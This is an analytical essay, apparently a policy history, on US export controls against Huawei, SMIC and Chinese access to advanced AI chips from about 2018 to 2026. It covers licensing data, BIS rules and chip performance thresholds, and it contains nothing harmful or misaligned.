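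Commerce marked just one of the 37, the geospatial software, as a unilateral control. The chemicals and chambers came from the Australia Group, and the six newest items came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Commerce argued that ECRA called for this approach. The argument had some support in the law's text, which describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind and requires the State Department to seek them.

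The same law also weakens Ross's claim. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* says that the effort to identify emerging technologies "should be in addition to traditional efforts" to update the multilateral lists. Washington normally adopts what the groups behind those lists agree, so it would probably have controlled most of the 37 without section 1758. Calling them emerging also did little for investment screening, because under the Code of Federal Regulations, items controlled through multilateral groups are already critical technologies, in a separate category from those identified under section 1758.

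Ross's number was therefore accurate, but most of what he counted was the routine work that Congress had wanted Commerce to go beyond. The number did not answer Cotton and Schumer's question about AI and quantum computing.

### Could anyone have written the list?

Under Raimondo, the department gave a different reply. Shepardson's Reuters report on the ten senators' letter quoted Commerce as saying that innovation "is not static" and that the work would never be "finished" or "complete". This is a fair reading of Section 1758, which does describe an ongoing process, but it is a poor excuse for identifying so little in nearly three years, because a list can be useful long before it is complete.

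Eric Hirschhorn, who ran BIS from 2010 to 2017, doubted that there was much to put on it. Hirschhorn, in *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, argued that Congress might have asked for a "null set", a category with almost nothing in it. His case against the two halves of the category was different:

- **Emerging technologies are too vague.** A rule against sending "any artificial intelligence technology to China" would not tell an exporter what was illegal, and American courts strike down laws that fail to give fair notice. Commerce has to wait until a technology has specific uses and measurable limits, which is how it already worked before ECRA.
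- **Foundational technologies are too common.** By the time a technology is the basis for many products, foreign companies usually sell it as well, so an American control achieves little.

The 37 items fit his prediction that the new process would produce much the same controls as the old one. Still, the geospatial rule is a counterexample to the first half of his argument, because BIS wrote a precise control on AI software by specifying what the software did and how it worked. Rafaelof reports that some commenters in 2018 had also proposed a narrower target, certain uses of high-end AI chips. Washington did eventually turn to chips. His second argument, the chip companies' objection to unilateral controls, is weaker where foreign suppliers depend on American tools, as many of Huawei's did.

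Hull was in charge of BIS during part of the delay, so he had a record to defend when he testified in 2023. He gave four reasons why the government struggled to identify and control AI and quantum computing. Experts disagreed about what counted as the state of the art, and many of the 2018 comments disputed that these were emerging technologies at all. The same technology could be harmless or dangerous, since the voice recognition in a phone might also let a soldier launch munitions by speaking. The United States did not lead in all parts of either field, so controls could be self-defeating. Controls were also hard to time, because acting too early would hold back research and waiting too long would miss the military use.

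The third reason is an argument for fewer controls and doesn't explain the delay. The others are more persuasive, especially since Hull admitted he still struggled to say where the limits for AI and quantum computing should be. He thought controls on particular uses and users would be easiest, though he wasn't sure they would be the most effective. None of this explains why an advisory committee took 21 months to meet, or why Commerce took two years to ask the public what "foundational" meant.

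### Licences for Huawei and SMIC

The charge of leniency began on 21 November 2019, three days after Cotton and Schumer's first letter, when they and 13 other senators of both parties objected that Commerce had started to approve sales to Huawei. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton and Schumer Request Suspension of Licenses Allowing U.S. Exports to Huawei* (2019) shows that they wrote to Trump, whose G-20 directive Ross said he was carrying out. They asked him to suspend the licenses until Commerce told Congress how it decided which sales were a threat.

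McCaul's letter to Ross of 9 November 2020 was much friendlier. In the version published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020), he applauded the new rules on Huawei and military users and asked for quarterly details of every licence application under them. In 2021 he had still not received the data, which BIS had said was too difficult and time-consuming to compile. That year, in the Committee's *McCaul Again Requests BIS Provide Information Asked for in November*, he said that "time and again" the agency favoured industry over national security.

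Commerce gave the committee licensing data in May 2021, and the committee voted to release it in October. Freifeld and Alper (2021), in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, reported these figures for November 2020 to April 2021:

| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Licences approved | 113 | 188 |
| Value of approved licences | $61 billion | nearly $42 billion |
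| Share of applications approved | about two thirds | more than nine in ten |
| Approved licences for non-sensitive goods | 80 | 121 |

The $103 billion total adds up what exporters, when applying for licences, hoped to sell over the next four years, not what they actually sold. Commerce said that companies use only about half of all licences. The foreign direct product rule inflated the Huawei figures further. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) explains, after August 2020 a company could need a licence for test equipment that would stay in another company's factory, if that factory made parts for Huawei. Approved applications also covered office furniture and exercise equipment.

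The approval rates are hard to interpret too. Companies knew the licensing policy and probably applied mostly for goods they expected BIS to approve, as Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* pointed out. More than half of the period they cover also fell after Ross left office. Senator Marco Rubio blamed Biden for the approvals, but Commerce replied that it was following policies set under Trump. A former senior Commerce official from the Trump administration defended those policies, saying they kept leading-edge technology from Huawei and SMIC without needlessly harming other exports.

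The data does show that neither listing was close to a ban. Most of the approved licences were for goods that needed one only because the buyer was on the Entity List, but 33 licences for Huawei and 67 for SMIC covered more sensitive items. Freifeld and Alper also cite an earlier Reuters report that Commerce approved $87 billion in licences for Huawei before Trump left office, all during Ross's tenure. That figure has the same weaknesses as a measure of trade, but it is hard to reconcile with a strict presumption of denial.

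The critics had a stronger case on SMIC. McCaul had warned that the presumption of denial in SMIC's listing was worded so narrowly that the listing might have almost no effect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) says that BIS later denied fewer than 1 percent of applications. That fits his warning, though the percentage alone can't show whether SMIC obtained machines it could use for advanced chips.

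By December 2023 McCaul was accusing BIS of allowing a "virtually unrestricted flow" of technology to companies under Chinese Communist Party control, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). The accusation is too strong for the companies on the Entity List. Between 2018 and 2023 BIS approved licences worth $335 billion involving listed Chinese companies, and denied, revoked or returned applications worth $545 billion. The $545 billion overstates how much BIS refused, because some of the returned applications were merely incomplete. The $335 billion also overstates how much it let through.

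## From Huawei to AI chips: how the tools were reused, 2022 to 2026

The Biden administration kept the controls on Huawei and SMIC, which had produced some results by 2022. Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Part of the drop came from selling Honor, its cheaper phone brand, but Huawei made that sale because it was struggling to get parts. The pressure built slowly because Huawei had stockpiled chips before the foreign direct product rule took effect. Hull cited a report that the stockpile lasted until the end of 2022, more than three and a half years after Commerce listed the company.

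SMIC was a less encouraging case. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights reported finding a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine, well past the 10-nanometre threshold Commerce had set in SMIC's listing. The discovery shows that the listing had not stopped SMIC from reaching 7 nanometres. It doesn't prove that lenient licensing was to blame, because SMIC may have made the chip on machines it already owned.

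Earlier that year, after Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS had applied the foreign direct product rule to a whole country for the first time. According to Hull, more than 30 allies matched or agreed to match the American controls on Russia. Washington now had evidence that the rule could work well beyond one company and that allies would sometimes join in.

*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House and State Department official, gives the clearest account of what Biden's officials learned from the earlier controls. McGuire said the administration decided to go further after seeing what happened when its predecessor restricted chipmaking machines. His examples were SMIC; Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker that nearly went out of business after Commerce listed it in 2018; and a 2019 Dutch decision, made at Washington's urging, to keep extreme ultraviolet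 machines out of China. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

### The October 2022 controls, part by part

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the new controls on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) combines a close copy of the Huawei rule with several measures that had no equivalent there.

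| Part | Inherited or new | Difference from the 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made goods for 28 listed Chinese entities (footnote 4) | Inherited | Applies the Huawei rule to other customers |
| Limits on advanced AI chips | New, enforced through the inherited product rule | Covers every buyer in China |
| Limits on supercomputers | New, enforced through the inherited product rule | Depends on how the buyer will use the goods |
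| Limits on supplying advanced chip factories | New | Depends on what the factory makes |
| Limits on US persons | Extension of an older weapons control | Covers people's work, even on goods outside US jurisdiction |
| Temporary general licence | Inherited | Protects supply chains that serve customers outside China |

For footnote 4, BIS reused the August 2020 version of the Huawei rule, the one without the design condition. It kept the customer test word for word and added encryption to the list of American technologies that trigger the rule.

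All 28 entities were already on the Entity List. They included five organisations that Commerce under Ross had listed in June 2019 for work on the fastest class of supercomputers, and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, which it had listed that October over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. BIS gave the same reason that had led to the Huawei rule, which was that many of the parts these customers wanted relied on American technology but were made outside the United States.

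The chip limits applied regardless of who the customer was. Under the 2020 rules, a Taiwanese foundry had to find out whether Huawei was involved. From October 2022 it also had to check whether a chip exceeded certain performance limits and was going to China. BIS also closed the route that HiSilicon had used, this time to every Chinese designer of advanced chips. A company headquartered in China now needed a US licence to send the production technology for such a chip to a foundry abroad if it had developed that technology with specified American software.

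The supercomputer rule applies to systems that can perform at least 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion calculations a second, at high precision within 41,600 cubic feet. A seller that knows a component will go into such a system may need a licence, even if the component is fairly ordinary. Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) points out that the definition doesn't depend on the type of chip, so the operator of a large commercial data centre might have to check whether the centre meets it.

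The factory rule dealt with the weakness in SMIC's listing. BIS now looked at what the factory made rather than whether a machine was uniquely required for advanced chips, so machines that could also serve older production lines no longer got easier treatment when bound for an advanced factory. Suppliers needed a licence for anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations if the factory made logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips beyond set limits. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial.

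The limits on US persons were the biggest step beyond what Commerce had done under Ross. American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to help an advanced Chinese chip factory, even to service a foreign machine with no American content. The law firm Fenwick called this "broad and unusual" because export controls normally apply to goods, while sanctions apply to people. BIS already had controls on Americans who assist foreign weapons programmes, but those were narrower.

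### The legal basis and the missing credit

Like the Commerce Department under Ross, BIS relied on ECRA and its exemption from publishing a draft. BIS said it had not used section 1758, which requires a comment period, because of "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". This explanation concerned chipmaking equipment, but BIS controlled the AI chips on the same ground, "regional stability".

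Congress therefore got limits on AI hardware four years after it passed section 1758, but through a different part of the law. It may also have got some of the investment screening it wanted. Fenwick expected the new licence requirements to make most Chinese investments in affected American companies subject to mandatory CFIUS review.

Biden's officials described the controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* as building on "prior policies, company-specific actions" and other measures, without mentioning Huawei or the Trump administration. Outside lawyers immediately connected the controls to Huawei. Gibson Dunn traced the product rule from its use against Huawei, and then Russia, to its use against the 28 entities. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls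 on China* (2022) called the new rules the most restrictive against Chinese companies since the Huawei rule.

### Why the A100 needed a licence and the A800 did not

In 2022 exporters needed a licence to send an AI chip to China only if the chip met two thresholds. The first was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. The second was a processing score of at least 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation.

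Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both conditions. Nvidia lists its speed as 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. The score is the same for 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes at half the speed (312 × 16 = 4,992). Its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, keeping the same processing power but cutting the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second.

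| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Link speed, gigabytes a second | 600 | 400 |
| Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule | Yes | No |
| Licence needed for China under the 2023 rule | Yes | Yes |

In October 2023 BIS removed the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence, and the A800 now needed one. BIS also added a test for less powerful chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise combine several of them. The chip rule took effect on 16 November 2023, according to the National Law Review.

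BIS had made a similar correction in 2020, when it dropped the design condition from the Huawei rule after three months. BIS took a year to close the A800 gap. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with a score of 2,368, which later became the subject of a much more public dispute.

### Allies after the fact

BIS said it had briefed and consulted close allies before October 2022, but none of them had matching controls when the rule took effect. Chip companies had complained under Ross about US controls that allies did not match. The lack of matching controls was riskier for chipmaking machines than for Huawei's chips, because Dutch and Japanese companies made some of the world's best machines and the new rule did not stop them from selling to China.

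In January 2023, an American official acknowledged that Washington had reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan. Japan announced its restrictions on 31 March. Two weeks later, Hull told the China commission that without the agreement, China could have bought the foreign machines and defeated the purpose of the controls. He also expected the Dutch and Japanese rules to be narrower than the American ones.

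McGuire said in November 2025 that the allies restricted many advanced machines but still allowed sales of some deep ultraviolet machines, an older type of lithography equipment that Chinese factories need for their most advanced chips. He said allied companies could also service equipment at advanced Chinese factories, which American companies could not. A congressional investigation he cited found that between 2022 and 2024, two toolmakers, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies could not sell to. Their total revenue from China rose by 50 percent.

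These figures support SEMI's earlier warnings about foreign rivals, but the wider loss SEMI feared did not happen. In 2024 the three largest American toolmakers sold over $20 billion of equipment to China alone, close to the $21 billion of worldwide sales SEMI had thought the Huawei rule could affect. Chinese stockpiling probably increased the 2024 sales, and China may not keep buying at the same rate.

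Industry again complained about the lack of warning, since BIS invited comments only after it had issued the rule. Hull defended this practice, arguing that advance notice would have given Chinese companies more time to stockpile, as Huawei had done in 2020. He conceded that the conversation with companies was often one-way, because officials could not discuss classified evidence.

### What happened to Huawei and SMIC

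In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC made. Commerce had listed both companies under Ross, and together they had replaced much of what Huawei lost under the 2020 rule, though with technology that the leading foundries had surpassed years earlier.

McGuire argued that China had stalled there. In November 2025 it still could not make chips better than 7 nanometres at scale, and its most advanced factories had gone from two generations behind the leaders in 2019 to three. He put China's best AI chips at 20 percent of the processing power of the best American ones. He expected Huawei's best chip to have only 4 percent of the power of Nvidia's by the end of 2027, based on the two companies' published plans.

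McGuire had worked on such policies and wanted stricter controls, and some of his evidence suggests that the existing ones were not enough. China bought 90 deep ultraviolet machines from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and he expected it to make many more 7-nanometre AI chips. The effects of the American rules are also hard to separate from those of the Dutch decision of 2019, because McGuire attributed China's failure to get beyond 7 nanometres largely to its lack of extreme ultraviolet machines.

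### The same tools, extended and suspended

BIS returned to the product rule in December 2024, when it added 140 entities to the Entity List and created footnote 5 for advanced chip factories (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). Overseas subsidiaries of American toolmakers were selling listed Chinese factories equipment that their parent companies could not supply from the United States, a problem that would have been familiar to Ross.

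The new rule covered a foreign-made tool if it contained any American content or a single chip made with American technology. In 2019 the chip industry had asked Ross not to lower the content threshold from 25 percent to 10. BIS now lowered it to zero for these tools. But it exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, while it tried to persuade them to tighten their own rules. The exemption avoided a dispute with allies, but it meant the rule didn't cover the most important foreign toolmakers.

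Another fix concerned subsidiaries and renamed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists companies and their subsidiaries one by one, and Hull had warned in 2023 that a company could escape the controls by changing its name or address. He wanted every subsidiary covered automatically unless the exporter could show why one should be exempt. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), issued that September, did most of what he wanted by covering any company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities.

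The rule expanding end-user controls to affiliates lasted about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Chinese customers had suspected in 2019 that Washington was using Huawei as leverage in trade talks, and in this case the link between an export control and a trade deal was explicit.

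The Trump administration also reversed itself on Nvidia's chips. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and in July it said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, in return for 25 percent. The H200's processing score is about 15,800, more than three times the threshold that the A100 had narrowly exceeded. In January 2026 BIS changed its policy for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Commerce had also used case-by-case review in August 2020 to allow some 4G chips for Huawei, but it had not asked for a share of the revenue.

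### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them. In 2023 Hull cited reports that Chinese AI companies on the Entity List were renting access to controlled chips through intermediaries. The US government did not announce a rule on remote access until 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), data centres abroad now need a licence for advanced chips used to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also began requiring licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

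The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, Commerce replied that it had opened an investigation in 2024.

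Members of Congress had accused Ross's department of moving too slowly, and this time the same accusation came from inside the cabinet. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of announcing, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its rule.

The dispute was still growing in early December. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that Commerce had restricted seven Asian companies, while documents showed that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. White House adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls if investigators found that restricted chips had reached China (*US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

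Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, thought there was little doubt that restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They estimated that these chips drew more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The House has passed a bill on remote access, and senators have proposed tracking chips, letting Congress review licences, and compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls.

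### Ross on chip controls since 2025

In his April 2025 interview with Forbes, Ross, by then out of government, took no position on the new limits on the H20. He advised Lutnick that Washington would have to make "some sort of concessions" to get any from China.

That October he warned more directly about going too far. He told Roytburg (2025), in *‘Rare earths are a very useful weapon for China’*, that an embargo on advanced AI chips "could very well be interpreted as an act of war" and that China might respond by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

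By December 2026, Ross had the opposite concern. He warned against giving China too much access to advanced chips and said that loosening the restrictions would have severe consequences (Bennett, 2026, *US could face ‘severe’ consequences in China’s ‘relentless’ push for chip dominance*, Fox Business).

The two warnings are compatible if Ross wants to keep substantial limits without cutting China off completely. His department treated Huawei and SMIC similarly, refusing some sales and licensing others. But his fear of an embargo fits poorly with China's reaction to the October 2022 rules. Gibson Dunn had described those rules as an "effective embargo" on the technology for certain advanced chips and supercomputers, and China did not blockade Taiwan in response.

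Ross's position in the April 2025 interview is less clear, because he recommended concessions without saying whether they should include chip controls. By the time he warned Fox Business about loosening the controls, the administration had already traded some of them away.
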